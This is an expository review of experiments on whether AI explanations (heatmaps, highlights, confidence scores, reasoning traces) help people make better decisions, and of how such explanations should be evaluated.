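People can also understand a system but fail to predict what it will do. The tank game's participants could have known that the agent weighed gains against losses and still misjudged the result, because several options had similar values. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people who do well on one test of understanding might not do well on another, and recommend using more than one. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better. In the tank game, explanations also improved people's descriptions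 but not their predictions.

### Does understanding lead to better decisions?

At work, users usually see the aid's answer before they decide, so they need to know whether it is right rather than be able to predict it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's answers are also better at using the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

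The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants could see its formula and others could not. All the versions gave the same price for each apartment, so only the presentation differed. In the main experiment, participants first predicted the model's price, then saw it and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model, but they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. Following it more would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula corrected these errors less than people who could not.

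Users can calculate a model's price from its formula without judging whether an apartment is worth that much. If the formula adds a fixed sum for every bathroom, a user can work out the exact price the model gives a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms without considering that few buyers want three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a message pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw a formula also corrected the model's errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

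The formula helped people predict the system's output. It also drew their attention away from the errors, which they were still capable of spotting, and a prediction test did not measure that effect.

Knowledge of a system can be more useful when it covers the system's mistakes. In 2021 DARPA's Rutgers team reported a study of an AI that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Medical experts who had seen the team's example-based explanations successfully predicted the AI's diagnoses and were more willing to approve its use on cases where it was right than where it was wrong. The second result is closer to what a hospital needs, though experts who approve an AI's correct diagnoses don't necessarily make better diagnoses themselves.

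*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of test. In one, called a proxy task, people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In the other, they made actual decisions with the AI's help. Results on the first did not predict results on the second. A developer who used a prediction test to choose between two explanations could therefore pick the one that helps users less.

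## What experiments with explanations have found

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies of DARPA's explainable AI programme. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked on their own, for example as paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the manager who took over the programme in 2019, draws six lessons from these studies:

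- Users prefer an AI that explains its decisions to one that only gives decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can lower performance.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give the AI advice raises their trust well beyond what explanations achieve alone.

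The slides do not give the size of any of these effects, and the only evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. The teams' results are also hard to combine. Gunning and colleagues report in their 2021 retrospective that DARPA dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, because it seemed more valuable to try many approaches on many kinds of problem. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's study, including its task, users, explanations and analysis, so a high score did not mean that the explanations worked.

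The slides describe several successes, but none isolates the effect of an explanation on people's decisions. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, models that an attacker has secretly trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in an image. The user generates altered images, guesses the mark from them, and checks whether adding it to other images changes the model's answer. People with this tool outperformed the automated detection systems of September 2020. But the slides give no result for people without the tool, who might have beaten those systems too.

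Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation technique to correct an AI model. Their method checks whether the model bases its decision on the right part of an image. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft, with no user involved.

In the Rutgers team's chest X-ray study, radiologists were better at predicting the AI's answer than at telling whether the patient had a collapsed lung. The slides do not include results on whether the explanations improved their diagnoses.

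*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes another team's experience in the programme. It reports that users formed very wrong ideas of how an AI worked and were often hard to talk out of them. It also concludes that explanations must closely fit the situation in which people use them, which makes it risky to generalise from any one task.

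### Explanations and confidence scores

Many early experiments tested explanations with an AI that was far better than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight of them. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 51 percent accurate alone, the AI was 87 percent accurate, and the two together reached 75 percent. People working with the AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the eight. When the gap is this wide, an explanation can raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

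Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers judged whether each of 50 reviews, either all of beers or all of books, was positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI was based on RoBERTa, an early language model. It was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. They earned money for every correct answer and a bonus for a high score. In the review tasks, copying the AI was not enough to earn the bonus.

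Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its recommendation with a confidence score, such as 62.7 percent, and the rest saw an explanation as well. On the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer and, in some versions, words that supported the opposite answer. On the LSAT questions, the explanation was a short argument that a researcher had adapted from a preparation book or written by hand, because no software of the time could produce a reasonable one. Today's language models can write such arguments easily and are far more accurate than RoBERTa.

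On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 percent of the time. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88 percent, a difference chance could easily produce. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers picked the highlights by hand.

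The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already pointed to most of the AI's mistakes. Seven of its eight errors on the beer reviews fell among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who followed the AI on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they ignored it on the 25 doubtful reviews and got 82 percent of those right, their total would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89 percent, which is what people actually scored. A simple rule based only on the confidence score could therefore have achieved the whole gain, although real participants were surely less systematic and the doubtful reviews were probably harder for people too.

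Explanations of the AI's answer also made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent on the items the AI got wrong. Most people could spot these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

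People nevertheless liked the explanations. Among those judging beer reviews, 70 percent found the AI's help useful when it included hand-picked highlights, compared with 57 percent when it included only a confidence score. The figures were 65 and 49 percent for book reviews, and 63 and 45 percent for the LSAT. This fits DARPA's lesson about preference, but the explanations people preferred did not make them more accurate.

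### The cost of checking

If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the task takes to do, people have little reason to check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze that was 10, 25 or 50 squares across. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests.

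The explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the study that varied maze size, 340 people worked with or without the highlighted route. The route made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the large ones. The published estimate of this reduction is 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log odds. If so, and if people without the route followed half of the wrong suggestions, people with it would follow about 15 percent of them (6 to 29 percent). In a further analysis, the route also improved accuracy in the large mazes. This fits DARPA's lesson that the task has to be hard enough.

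When Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. Participants had to match each word to a square in the maze, which took much of the effort the explanation should have saved.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions when errors were easier to see. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who tried it followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, so with such a small sample the true rate may be a little above zero. But the result suggests that people do not follow an AI out of habit when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

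Higher pay also reduced over-reliance in another study, in which 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. A rough calculation shows why. If the AI is wrong one time in five, and checking always leads to the right exit, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The studies' basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes values time at 20 cents a minute, so a check is worth up to 30 seconds at the higher rate but only 0.6 seconds at the lower one. Highlighting reduces over-reliance by making checks quick enough to fall within that limit. Money can't be the only motive for checking, though, because highlighting also reduced over-reliance in the study that paid no bonus, and some participants simply enjoyed the mazes.

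Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account explains some of the earlier null results. Judging whether a review is positive may be so easy that an explanation saves no effort. LSAT questions are hard, but an explanation may not save effort there either, because checking whether a written argument for an answer is sound is also hard.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the highlighted route contained everything a person needed to verify the answer, and a wrong answer always came with a visible error. Most explanations are less complete. If an AI highlights part of a photograph, the user learns which part it relied on, but that alone may not show whether its answer is right.

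### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations can help professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

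All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a problem. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas of the image the AI flagged as suspicious. The scores were the same in both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items and the share of sound items that a person judged correctly. Heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95 percent interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points on the X-rays (1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy counts a group of seven images as heavily as a group of 43, so the number of mistakes is a clearer measure. The table gives mistake counts calculated from the percentages that Senoner and colleagues report.

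| Average mistakes per person | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards passed, of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Sound boards rejected, of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| X-rays with lesions missed, of 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Clear X-rays flagged, of 43 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 3 |

In the factory, heatmaps reduced both misses and false alarms, and workers who had them did slightly better than the AI alone. On the X-rays, heatmaps reduced only false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI (83.8 against 82.2 percent), but were right on only about 79 percent of all images, while the AI was right on 90 percent. They found more lesions than the AI but raised far more false alarms. Whether they beat the AI therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to order an unnecessary scan.

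Heatmaps did not measurably slow people down. Factory workers averaged 4.9 seconds per image with heatmaps and 5.0 seconds without, and radiologists averaged 10.3 seconds with them and 10.7 without. The factory result is consistent with a slowdown of up to about 0.7 seconds per image, which would add a little over two minutes to a batch of 200. Heatmaps take time to look at, but they can also save time by showing people where to look.

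Expertise does not seem to have been essential for benefiting from heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with workers from Mechanical Turk, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The factory workers could all compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. If the online workers had the same picture, they could have checked a highlighted component without knowing electronics.

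Fourteen percent of the images contained a problem, more than these workers and radiologists normally see, which limits what the experiments can show about ordinary work. The experiments also had no group without the AI, so they cannot show whether the score itself helped.

### Explanations that fail or do harm

Explanations from general-purpose software have done less well in other professional tasks. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts at the company Feedzai decided whether to approve real online purchases from the company's records. The analysts saw an AI's score, either alone or with an explanation from one of three popular methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter). These methods estimate how much each fact about a purchase, such as its price, contributed to the score. None of them improved the analysts' decisions.

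With a heatmap of a circuit board, the worker can look at the highlighted component and see whether it is faulty. But an analyst who learns from a list of contributing facts that a high price raised the fraud score still has to decide whether this expensive purchase is fraudulent, and the explanation provides no new evidence about that. This difference may be why the methods failed, though the study did not test it.

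Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers, a problem that conference organisers face. Participants did a simpler version, matching a summary to one of several articles. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident, and most found the highlights helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than with the AI's score alone.

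The highlights could mislead because they showed what had influenced the AI rather than what the user needed. In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, but the standard methods did not highlight that phrase clearly, so a reader focusing on the highlights could easily miss it. The researchers then built a method that highlighted passages similar to the summary, whether or not the AI had used them, so strictly speaking it does not explain the AI. People who saw these highlights did better than people who saw only the score.

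An explanation can also be false when the AI's answer is right. A language model might correctly identify a building as Baroque but give a reason that applies to Gothic buildings. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 160 people learning to classify buildings by architectural style. Participants either worked without AI or received correct AI advice with no explanation, a correct explanation, or a wrong explanation.

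Wrong explanations lowered performance while people were using the AI, even though copying its advice would have given the right answer. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had seen wrong explanations were still worse at classifying buildings by themselves, and their descriptions of how to do it contained flawed reasoning. An experiment that ended when the AI was switched off would have missed this lasting harm. The finding gives some support to DARPA's lesson that measures change over time. Few other experiments test that lesson, because most last a single session.

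*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports related effects from an experiment in which 136 people identified birds from photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and answered again. The explanation was either a written description or a set of similar photographs, and each person saw both correct and incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. Novices are probably most at risk, since they often know too little to notice that a description does not fit the bird.

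Both experiments are a reason to measure the accuracy of explanations separately from the accuracy of answers. If a developer reports only that an AI's answers are right 95 percent of the time, readers can't tell how often its explanations are right.

### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. A trace looks like an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It can still help a user who only wants to check the answer, because they can test each step against the question.

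In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested which way of laying out a trace makes errors easiest to find. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it got right in all six. They then inserted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, into some of the traces. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for errors in one problem laid out in all six formats, and did other tasks with two more problems. At the end, the participants chose their favourite format.

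| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct traces | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 people | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

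(The other five people saw no difference.)

Plain reasoning did best on both measures of error-finding. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, even though these support checking less well. The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The plan format beat plain reasoning as the overall favourite by only two votes. People most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and it came a close second to plain reasoning in how well they located them.

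The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Each person judged only one trace per format in this part of the study, and the percentages correspond to about 2 false alarms in 26 correct traces for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems. Chance could easily produce that difference. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning (about 21 of 22) and the plan format (about 12 of 21) is much less likely to be due to chance. But the inserted errors differed between formats, so some may have been easier to find.

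GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models have since overtaken it. They make fewer simple mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to find than a wrong sum that a researcher inserted. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how layout affects checking than of how often people would catch a current model's errors. Its main results also cover accuracy and ratings rather than time, so a format could slow people down without those results showing it.

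Besides finding faulty steps, users need to decide whether to accept an answer and, if it is wrong, get a better one. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that measures both of these abilities. Participants see a model's answers with either ordinary reasoning or reasoning written to help users check it. The researchers score how often participants correctly judge an answer as right or wrong, and how often their feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer. The second score measures correctability.

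Fluent reasoning may also persuade people when it shouldn't. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations increased people's reliance on incorrect outputs from language models. Tone is one possible reason. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied both the correctness of a model's reasoning and how confident it sounded, to separate their effects on trust. Comparing only confident, correct reasoning with hesitant, faulty reasoning would not show which difference affected trust.

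### When explanations help

Explanations worked best where users could check them directly against the item. In the large mazes, people could see whether the route crossed a wall, and in the factory, they could look at the highlighted component. Checking was also much less work than searching the whole maze or board. Explanations that described the AI's reasons but left the user to do most of the task, as in the fraud study, usually brought no gain.

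For an explanation to help, people must also be making mistakes that it can correct. Bansal's participants and the factory workers both saw a score showing how sure the AI was, but only the factory workers did better when an explanation was added. One likely reason is that they were using the score poorly. Without heatmaps, they did clearly worse than the AI alone, mostly because they rejected good boards that it had passed. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. Bansal's participants found out after every item whether they had been right, and they already did better than the AI with the score alone.

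Results are also mixed beyond these few studies. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference on average. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explainability had both positive and negative effects.

DARPA's claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong held in some experiments and failed in others. It held in the factory experiment, where workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 86.4 percent for workers without them. Heatmaps helped less when the AI was right, raising the share of correct decisions from 93.5 to 98.6 percent. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations also reduced errors among people without medical training reading radiology reports, whether the AI was right or wrong.

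The claim did not hold for the chest X-rays. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right answers (82.1 percent, compared with 72.4 percent) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent). The AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the drop on wrong answers is much less certain than the gain on right ones. In experiments with beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations also led to better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

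Whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong answer probably depends on whether the explanation itself looks wrong. A route through a wall looks wrong, and so does a heatmap that marks a faultless component. But a negative beer review can contain praise, and an AI that misclassifies the review as positive will highlight that praise, so the explanation supports the mistake. A faint shadow on an X-ray may be just as hard to dismiss once a heatmap has drawn attention to it.

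The cases an AI gets wrong may contribute little to the total gain from explanations, even when explanations improve accuracy most on those cases. The factory AI was wrong on about five boards in 200. Heatmaps helped workers get, on average, about half a board more right among those five, and about ten more among the 195 on which the AI was right. Almost all of the improvement came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was correct.

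## Whether task performance is the right measure of an explanation

Heatmaps made factory workers better at finding faulty circuit boards. Highlighted words made readers of beer reviews like the AI's help more, but no more accurate. To conclude that the heatmaps were good explanations and the highlights poor ones, a researcher has to accept an argument with four premises:

1. People need an explanation in order to do a task.
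2. The task has answers that an experimenter can score.
3. The test resembles real use.
4. Any gain in the score comes from the content of the explanation.

If all four are true, the better of two explanations is the one people perform better with. Each is false in some situations, but the experimenter can often fix the test and still use performance as the measure.

### People who want an explanation but make no decision

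The standard experiment gives the explanation to someone deciding about an item, but many people want explanations for other reasons. Turek lists developers, who use them to modify a system, and regulators, who use them to check that its decisions are defensible and lawful. Someone refused a loan may want grounds for an appeal.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. A bank can measure how well a model predicts repayment, but it can't list every way the model might discriminate. An explanation lets people check the model's reasoning against goals that the score doesn't capture. If that is what explanations are for, a score on the original task will miss most of their value.

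Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They call the joint performance of the person and the AI, and the person's reliance on the AI, "not relevant" to auditing. They recommend measuring whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations match how the system really works and cover enough cases.

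But an auditor also has a task, and an experimenter can score it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat debugging and auditing as decisions with measurable results. A developer's score is the corrected model's accuracy on new items, and an auditor's score depends on whether they identify a fault the experimenter already knows about.

For example, an experimenter could build 40 hiring models and train 20 of them to mark down older applicants. Suppose auditors without explanations flag 11 of the 20 biased models and 6 of the 20 sound ones, while auditors with explanations flag 15 of the biased models and 4 of the sound ones. d′ is 0.65 without explanations and 1.52 with them, so the explanations helped.

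Guo and colleagues tried a version of this, in which the auditor had to tell whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Explanations based on five of the model's internal features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. However, the auditor was another language model, so the study is an example of how to run such a test but doesn't measure how well people would do. Researchers can also plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and Doshi-Velez and Kim are most concerned about the faults nobody has thought of.

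Explanations are harder to score when they are meant to help someone appeal a decision. In a 2023 blog post about a talk by Ulrike Luxburg, Jessica Hullman describes a conflict of interest between the people who give explanations and the people who receive them. A lender has little reason to reveal what decided an application, because applicants could then change that detail to get approved. Popular explanation methods can give very different accounts of the same prediction, so the lender can pick a convenient one. An explanation could therefore help loan officers but be useless to the applicant.

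An experimenter could instead count how often applicants win appeals against wrong refusals. But as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Many people would also say the applicant deserves an honest reason even if no appeal could succeed. That is a claim about fairness, which a performance score can neither support nor refute.

### Decisions without a reliable answer

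In his 2021 slides, Turek asks how to evaluate decision-making "when there is no right answer". A medic who can evacuate only one of two badly wounded people faces such a decision. Turek proposes giving the same scenarios to a reference group and comparing the responses of the person or AI under test with the spread of the group's responses. He takes the idea from medical imaging, where several radiologists outline the same tumour slightly differently.

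If seven of ten experienced medics would evacuate the first casualty and three the second, a novice who picks the second has made an ordinary choice rather than an error. A novice who evacuates neither has done something no experienced medic would do. An explanation would count as good if it brought novices' choices closer to those of the experienced group. Because this measures agreement with the group, any prejudice the group shares would count as skill, and an explanation that helped novices notice something the experts had missed would lower their score.

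The experimenter's answer key may be wrong even when a right answer exists. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts re-examined answers to six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63 percent of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong.

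Errors in the answer key matter more as the AI gets better. If an AI is right on 99 percent of two-choice items, the answer key is right on 98 percent, and their errors are independent, then about two thirds of the AI's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key.

Errors in the answer key can make a helpful explanation look harmful. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 images in a test of 200, and the AI is right on all 10. People accept the AI's answer on 4 of them without an explanation and on 8 with one. The explanation helps them get 4 more images right, but the experimenter records 4 more errors. Those recorded errors would cancel out a gain of 4 images on the rest of the test.

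Ergonomists avoid errors in the answer key when they build their own test items, since an experimenter who has merged a knife into an X-ray image knows that it is there. When the items come from real life, experts can recheck those on which the AI and the key disagree. They should also recheck a sample of the items on which the two agree, or they will correct only the errors that lower the AI's score.

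### How closely the test must resemble real use

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. The most realistic, which they call application-grounded, has experts do the real task or part of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. They suggest that an important baseline is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output, or say how an item would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation or the model, such as how few facts it uses, and treats that as a sign of quality.

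The simpler tests are cheaper, but their value depends on how well they predict the results of realistic ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate after experiments have shown that people can understand the kind of model in question. Without such experiments, a researcher who shortens an explanation from ten facts to three can't tell whether the change makes it easier to understand.

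The results already described are mixed. Heatmaps helped online workers almost as much as they helped factory workers, so the cheaper test with online workers would have given nearly the right answer. But an aid for baggage screening helped students far more than it helped certified screeners. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results from prediction tests did not forecast the results of actual decisions.

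*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) warns that much research assumes one person doing one task with one program. Most workers use several systems at once, and their colleagues may have different goals, so even an experiment with experts can be unrealistic. A radiologist with a quiet room and 50 images may read explanations that they would ignore on a busy ward.

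Performance can still be the right measure, but a score from a simple test is indirect evidence. Researchers need to check how good that evidence is by testing the same few explanations at two levels and seeing whether they rank in the same order. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table for these comparisons, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and performance in the cells. Filling it would be expensive, as they admit. Ten tasks and ten methods, for example, would take 100 realistic experiments.

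### Empty explanations

People can respond to the presence of an explanation without using its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, recount an experiment by Langer and others at a library copying machine. A researcher asked to go ahead of people to copy five pages. 60 percent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The rate was almost as high, at 93 percent, when the researcher said only that they had to make copies.

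Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people without an explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten with a real explanation did, and so did four of the ten who were told, as a placebo, that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Both groups with explanations also tended to report more trust than the group without.

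A difference of four to none between groups of ten has a p value of about 0.09, so this is weak evidence. The placebo also had a little content, because it promised that the recommended meal would bring the best result. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so this promise may have persuaded them, rather than the mere appearance of a reason.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) provides better evidence from a larger experiment. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and some of them saw the AI's answer with ten highlighted words. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting ten random words raised it by 7. The 3-point difference is uncertain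 by roughly ±3 points, so the choice of words may have contributed very little. A researcher who compared the real highlights only with no highlights would have attributed all 10 points to the choice of words.

Meaningless explanations don't always persuade. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. An experimenter can't predict whether a meaningless explanation will sway people toward the AI or away from it, so the safest course is to include one as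 a separate condition.

An employer can disregard the cause of the 7-point gain only while the AI is much better than its users. Random highlights contain no information about which of the AI's answers are right, so they can only make people follow it more or less often, or read more carefully. With a poor AI, the same increase in agreement would lower accuracy.

### The most an explanation could add

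A gain of 3 points might be nearly all that was possible or only a small part of it. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the largest possible gain before running the experiment. They imagine an ideal user who knows exactly how everything visible in an item relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice.

This invented case uses the scoring from their own medical example. A doctor sees 100 patients with a suspicious mole, 40 of whom have a disease. For each patient, the doctor decides whether to take a biopsy (a tissue sample). A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Deciding against a biopsy scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50 percent. The doctor's AI aid often mistakes pen marks on the skin for signs of disease.

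| AI's answer | Pen mark | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | No | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious | Yes | 20 | 5 |
| Clear | Yes or no | 50 | 8 |

Someone who knew only that 40 percent of the patients had the disease would biopsy no one and score 50. The ideal user biopsies the 30 patients in the top row and scores 27 + 70 × 0.5 = 62. Guo and colleagues call the difference of 12 the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain from the images and the AI's answers.

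Suppose doctors without an explanation do a biopsy whenever the AI answers "suspicious". They score 32 + 50 × 0.5 = 57, which leaves 5 points for an explanation to add. These 5 points are the human-complementary value.

Now the doctors get an explanation that outlines what the AI relied on, so they can see when it was a pen mark. They skip the biopsy for 12 of the 20 patients with marks, 3 of whom have the disease. This loses 3 points and gains 6, which raises the score by 3 to 60. That increase is the behavioural value, and it is 60 percent of the possible improvement. If another group of doctors saw outlines around random patches of skin and gained 1 point, the content of the real outlines would account for the other 2.

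A perfectly rational user gains nothing from the outlines, because that user has already seen the pen marks and knows what they mean. Guo and colleagues prove that such a user learns nothing from any explanation derived from the item and the AI's output.

If the doctors had already been ignoring the pen marks, they would have scored 62 without help, and no explanation could have raised their score. Guo and colleagues think something like this happened in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own answers already reflected, so a calculation beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result. In that situation, failing to improve performance is poor evidence against the explanation.

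Whether the explanation helps also depends on the scoring. If missing the disease is more dangerous, deciding against a biopsy might score only 0.2. A biopsy is then worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of disease, and the patients with pen marks have a 25 percent chance. Doctors who follow the AI now score 42, the same as the ideal user. Those who skip the 12 biopsies lose 3 points and gain 2.4, so they score 41.4. The explanation affects doctors' decisions in the same way as before, but it now slightly lowers their score instead of raising it.

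When people disagree about how serious each error is, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the possible gain under a range of scoring rules and reporting the smallest. As with the benchmark for reliance, researchers have to group similar images to estimate what an ideal user could achieve, and the estimate depends on how they group them.

### When the AI is far better than the user

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people working alone did little better than chance, while the AI was right on 87 percent of the reviews. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by about 21 percent, to roughly 62 percent. Adding a statement that the AI was highly accurate brought it to roughly 74 percent, still less than they would have scored by copying every answer.

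Explanations shown with the AI's answers helped about as much as the statement of its accuracy. Lai and Tan also found that people followed the AI more when they saw any figure for its accuracy, even a low one. When copying the AI is the best strategy, anything that makes people copy it raises their score on a performance test, and a slogan might do that just as effectively as a true account of the AI's reasoning.

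A test of task performance can give the same score to users who catch some of an AI's errors and users who catch none. For example, suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 items. With one explanation, users copy every answer and get 950 right. With another, they correct 10 of the AI's 50 errors but also reject 10 of its right answers, so they also get 950 right.

Then someone replaces the camera, and the accuracy of both the AI and the first group falls to 60 percent. If the second group keeps accepting and rejecting answers at the same rates, it gets about 67 percent right. An experimenter can still use task performance to measure this advantage by including a block of items on which the AI's accuracy has dropped, much as ergonomists test an aid in its failure modes.

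Explanations of a superior AI can have other uses. A developer may be able to use the 10 corrected errors to improve the model, and a novice may learn the task from the explanations. But Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system needs no explanations if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied it and tested it in practice so well that they trust its decisions. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that work without explanations.

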